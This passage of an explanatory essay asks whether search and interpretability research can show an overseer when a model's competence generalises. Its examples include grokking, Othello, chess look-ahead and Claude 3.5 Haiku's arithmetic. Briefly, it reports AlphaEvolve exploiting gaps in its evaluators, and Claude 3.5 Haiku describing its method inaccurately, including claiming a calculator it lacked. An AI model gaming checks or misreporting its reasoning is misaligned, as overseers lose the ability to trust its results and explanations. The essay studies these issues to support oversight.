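Skill built on search therefore does not always fail in unfamiliar situations. Search can outperform learned judgement there if it uses the true rules and has the right goal. But when it has to stop before the outcome is clear, its results are only as good as its evaluation function. An overseer can ask which component the system relies on in the new situation and whether that component still works there.

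Suppose a hospital uses a program that searches for the best timetable for its operating theatres. The limits on staff hours are explicit rules, so the program can adapt to an unusual mix of staff without retraining. It scores each timetable using a learned estimate of how long each operation takes. If surgeons introduce a new operation and the program underestimates its length, it will score every timetable that includes the operation too highly. During an emergency, the program may estimate times accurately but optimize for the wrong goal, such as completing as many routine operations as possible.

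A Go program can search using the exact rules of the game, but a program that plans a patient's treatment has to search through a model of how the patient will respond, and that model may be wrong. More search inside the model can't reveal its errors, so an overseer has to compare its predictions with what happens to patients.

One practical test is to give the system much more time to search on the same unfamiliar cases. If its errors mostly disappear, as they did when KataGo stopped giving away stones, the evaluation was wrong but the consequences were close enough for the search to find. If the errors persist, as they did with the original circular attack, the overseer should suspect the evaluation or the goal. Extra search can even make the results worse by exploiting flaws in the evaluation function, as AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its evaluators.

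## Whether inspecting a model's workings can settle the question

An engineer can tell where KataGo's search ends and its network begins because people wrote the search but not what the network contains. A language model is almost all network. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's researchers say they don't understand how their models do most of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to find out by working out what a network's internal numbers compute. Their clearest success so far is explaining a small network that can do only one kind of sum.

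### From memory to a rule

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on the correct answers to about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible questions, without giving it the rule.

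The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the rest, like a student who has memorised a list. Nothing seemed to change for thousands more passes through the training questions, but after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen questions rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

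Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule the network had learned, which turns addition into rotation. With the numbers in order around one circle, it would work like this:

1. Give each number a position on the circle, described by the cosine and sine of its angle. 55 is at 175.2°, or (−0.997, 0.083), and 71 is at 226.2°, or (−0.692, −0.722).
2. Combine the two positions using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (0.75, 0.66), which is the position of 13. Nothing has to subtract 113, because a full turn ends where it began.
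3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the result. 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998, which is too close for comfort.

The actual network avoids this near-tie by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one of them, each number lies 14/113 of a turn past the number before it, so consecutive numbers are far apart. If the five circles count equally, the correct answer, 13, scores 5, while 12 and 14 score about −2 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

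A network's numbers may contain circles that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether it used them by removing parts of its computation. Removing any one of the five circles' contributions to the output sharply raised the network's error, while removing everything else cut the error by 70%. When they also deleted the ten quantities that carry the circles' sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

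Repeating the same interventions at earlier stages of training showed that the network spent about 1,400 passes memorising answers. Over the next 8,000 passes, it built the rotation method and came to rely on it even for questions it had already memorised, but its results on unseen questions barely improved. Those results jumped only when the network lost the memorised answers. A penalty on large internal numbers drove the change, and networks trained without this or a similar penalty never showed the jump.

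During those 8,000 passes, inspection could detect a rule that a test score would miss. But an overseer of the finished network would not need to look inside, because a computer can check all 12,769 answers in moments. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes memorising and generalising to two families of circuits within one network, where a circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a computation. On this account, a network can hold a memorised list of answers and a general rule at the same time, and training shifts the balance between them.

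### Looking with the wrong tool

Follow-up studies show how much the interpretation of a network depends on the tools used to analyze it. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier researchers found no tidy pattern in these networks, which seemed to use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to analysis with a mathematical tool suited to addition. Using the right tool, it finds that the network converts multiplication into addition.

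A network can multiply modulo 7 by adding positions in a list. Divided by 7, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 appears once. To multiply 2 by 6, the network adds their positions in this list, second and third, and takes the fifth entry, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves 5 when divided by 7. The network can do the addition by rotation. Someone looking for ordinary multiplication could miss this method, so failing to find a rule in a network is weak evidence that it has none.

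*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the rotation method in a quite different kind of network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings had produced different circuits for the same sums, though it argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. So an overseer who has decoded one network can't assume another with the same score works the same way.

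### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to respond to the claim that language models only match surface patterns. They distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what the system connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the many forms in which one thing appears. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in another language or in a photograph. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern affects what the model writes.

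State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and can keep track of a changing situation. The main evidence for tracking is the Othello network that Freeborn also discusses. It predicted legal moves even in a quarter of the game left out of its training. Here too, the first attempt to read the network partly failed. Researchers could not find a simple code for black and white discs, but a later team looked for "mine" and "yours" instead and could read the whole board almost perfectly.

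Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a network trained on modular addition, which replaced thousands of separate answers with one short method that also works for cases that were not in its training data.

A sceptic can object that researchers can find many things in a complicated system without the system understanding them. An expert can find jet streams in a climate model's output, for example, but nobody thinks the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form and uses it, since changing the stored board changed the moves the network predicted.

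This is a good reply, and it partly specifies the "richness" of processing that Block could not define. It is less clear whether the addition network has grasped a principle. EQUATION can predict falls on the Moon once someone changes g, but the addition network has no input for the modulus, so it can't compute 55 + 71 on a clock with 109 hours. By Woodward's standard, it fails an obvious what-if question. An ability theorist could add that each of these mechanisms explains an ability, and that having the ability is what counts as understanding. Inspection supplies facts that both sides can accept, but it can't settle what "understanding" should mean.

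### Rules and shortcuts side by side

Beckmann and Queloz also find that a language model usually relies on more than one mechanism at once. It has room for a great many, and training puts little pressure on it to discard the poor ones. They call the result a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name separately favours basketball. Both effects raise the probability of basketball here, but separate effects can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other parts of the model respond to whether the argument's statements sound plausible. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than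 an equally valid one about apples being fruits.

A model's memorisation can be partly separated from its reasoning. In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, researchers removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite memorised text and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived.

When a model mixes sound principles with shortcuts, its good answers are weaker grounds for trusting it. People, they argue, look for a few principles that explain many things, and can override a shortcut when they notice it failing. In a model, many shortcuts may outweigh a sound principle, and a high score does not show whether the principle or the shortcuts produced it. This resembles Freeborn's fractured understanding, except that here the good rule and the bad one may cover the same case.

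### Arithmetic by partial rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a single clean method in a model, because schools teach one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They identified the parts of the network that account for 96% of its performance and then studied individual neurons.

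Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to a partial rule. One neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result falls in that range. Others respond to a property of the numbers, such as the first one being even. No single rule picks out 158, but many of them raise its score a little, so it ends up highest.

They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer. When it made mistakes, it had enough relevant rules, but they gave the right answer slightly too little support.

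In the one model whose training the researchers could follow, arithmetic relied on partial rules from the earliest stage at which the model was any good at it, and these rules grew gradually. The researchers saw no sudden change like the one in the modular addition network. One reason may be that Llama 3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to learn the schoolbook method of working digit by digit.

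These models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which solve open problems in mathematics. A model that writes out its steps or runs a program also doesn't have to do a sum in a single pass through its network. The result shows that correct answers can hide how a model reached them, but it doesn't establish the limits of current models.

### Asking the model how it did it

Asking a model about its method takes less work than tracing its computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92. Another used a small stored table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

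Anthropic's researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when the researchers traced how it had produced that answer, they found the same two routes as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do sums in a separate process. In another test, the model wrote that it had used a calculator to find a cosine, though it had none, and its internal activity suggested that it had guessed.

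People also misdescribe how they think, and Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Wrong accounts are still a problem for any test that counts explanations as evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku can explain addition in its own words, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. The arithmetic in its explanation is correct, but the explanation misdescribes what the model did, so an overseer can't use it to predict where the model's sums will go wrong.

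The part of the network that holds the stored table was also active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and when it worked out a journal's publication year from its volume number. In one case, the journal's volumes were counted from 1959, so volume 36 dated from 1995. When the researchers swapped in the table entry for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. A look-up table can therefore be one part of a general ability, so LOOK-UP and EQUATION are a poor guide to what an overseer will find in a language model.

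### Look-ahead in a single pass

Search can also take place inside a network. Leela Chess Zero's network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess even without its search program, when it processes each position only once before picking a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network recognises good moves by their appearance or works out what will follow. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not.

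In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. The network treats each square separately, so the researchers could tamper with its information about a single square. They found three signs that it was considering the later move:

- Tampering with the square of White's second move, h4 in this puzzle, did unusual damage to the choice of the first. The average effect was enough to cut a 50% probability for the right move to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging of the unrelated squares in each puzzle, which would cut it to about 37%.
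- One part of the network carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. The researchers cut that link by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles this would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.
- A simple program that read the network's internal activity could name White's second move 92% of the time. The same method managed 15% on a network with random numbers, so the program was not solving the puzzles itself.

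Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they studied only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose hard puzzles, so the network may handle quieter positions by recognising patterns. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued the work on the same network and found more links that carry such information. Other researchers have since found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

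These results make it even harder to separate search from understanding by counting attempts. Leela's network examines only one position in a single pass, the lowest possible count, yet its computation takes into account a move two turns ahead. It learned to do this from games in which a search program chose the moves. Training thus turned the results of explicit search into a faster process that works partly by looking ahead and partly, it seems, by judgement.

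### Solutions the network finds and drops

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it fails. They found a way to read off which move the network would choose if it stopped after any of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the network's top choice was the right move at some middle layer but a wrong one by the end.

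All three of the earlier signs of look-ahead were still present in the forgotten puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The network's last layers overrode the look-ahead. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Another part of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of cases.

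Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network failed the forgotten puzzles because it had learned to prefer safe play, which works in most games but not in these positions. To test this, they pushed the network's activity away from guarding against the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of those puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so caution was sometimes right.

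The search that produces the network's training data favoured the right move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so bad training targets were not the cause. The full program also solves many of these puzzles when it has enough time to search, and in these cases explicit search corrects a network that had already found the answer and discarded it.

### What limits inspection

The forgotten puzzles show that information in a network may have little effect on what the network does. Researchers could read a taxi's location from the activity of Vafa and colleagues' street network, even though the network's routes implied an impossible map. The orbit experiment raised the same doubt about forces. Only an intervention can show that a network uses the information researchers read from it, and even then, as in chess, something else may decide the answer.

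A mechanism found on some inputs may also be absent or weak on others. The Othello network's reliance on its internal representation of the board seemed to weaken near the end of the game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain. Nanda and colleagues could test their account on every possible input, but nobody can do that for a language model.

Size is another obstacle. Even the one-layer addition network took a lot of manual work to decode, and according to the paper on it, the measures used apply only to small networks on that task. For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues study a "replacement model", which replaces some of the original parts with approximations that are easier to interpret. An account of the replacement may leave out something that matters in the original. In some of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers had to push the activity they had identified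 far beyond its normal range before the output changed, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Nikankin and colleagues point out that they sorted neurons into kinds of rule that people can recognise, and a model may divide up arithmetic in ways that nobody has thought to try. Inspection succeeded for multiplication and Othello because someone eventually asked the right question, but for most of what a language model does, an overseer cannot know whether anyone has asked the right question yet.

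### What an overseer can use now

Inspection can show an overseer which questions to ask, even if it explains only part of a model. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, decoded a small network that adds long numbers and could explain a rare kind of sum on which it did badly. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) gives the example 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through every column. If the digits are random, about one five-digit sum in 22,000 is like this. A test of 1,000 random sums therefore has less than a 5% chance of including one, but someone who knows how the network handles carrying can write one immediately.

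An overseer can also check whether the mechanism behind good test results is at work in a new case. There are three things to do:

1. Find the mechanism on the test cases, and confirm that disabling it spoils the answers.
2. See whether it is active on the new case.
3. Disable it there too, and see whether the answer changes.

An Anthropic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how this might work in a hospital. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain near the liver, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description never named the condition, but the model's activity contained patterns associated with it. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model instead suggested loss of appetite,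 which fits a gallbladder problem. If the patterns were missing for a similar patient, a doctor would have reason to doubt even a sensible-looking suggestion. The researchers stress that this was one textbook case and that their tools don't justify relying on a model without medical experts.

The chess results show how the check can mislead. In many forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead is active and disabling it makes the right move less likely, yet the network plays a different move. An overseer therefore has to ask whether the mechanism produces the final answer or something overrides it. Comparing the last two layers would help, since most forgotten solutions survive until almost the last step. But a disagreement between layers doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because the network often ranks poor moves highest in its middle layers before choosing a good one, and the final layer generally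 helps on puzzles it solves.

Inspection can justify rejecting a model more easily than it can justify trusting one. If suppressing the internal pattern that identifies the hospital changes a pneumonia model's diagnosis, the overseer knows enough to reject the model for use at other hospitals. Finding that the model also represents the lungs accurately would be encouraging, but it might still rely on the hospital to diagnose the next patient.

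All these checks require access to the model's internal numbers. A hospital can run them on an open-weight model if it can find someone with the skill to do so. For a commercial model that it reaches only over the internet, it has to rely on the developer or an outside auditor to run them.
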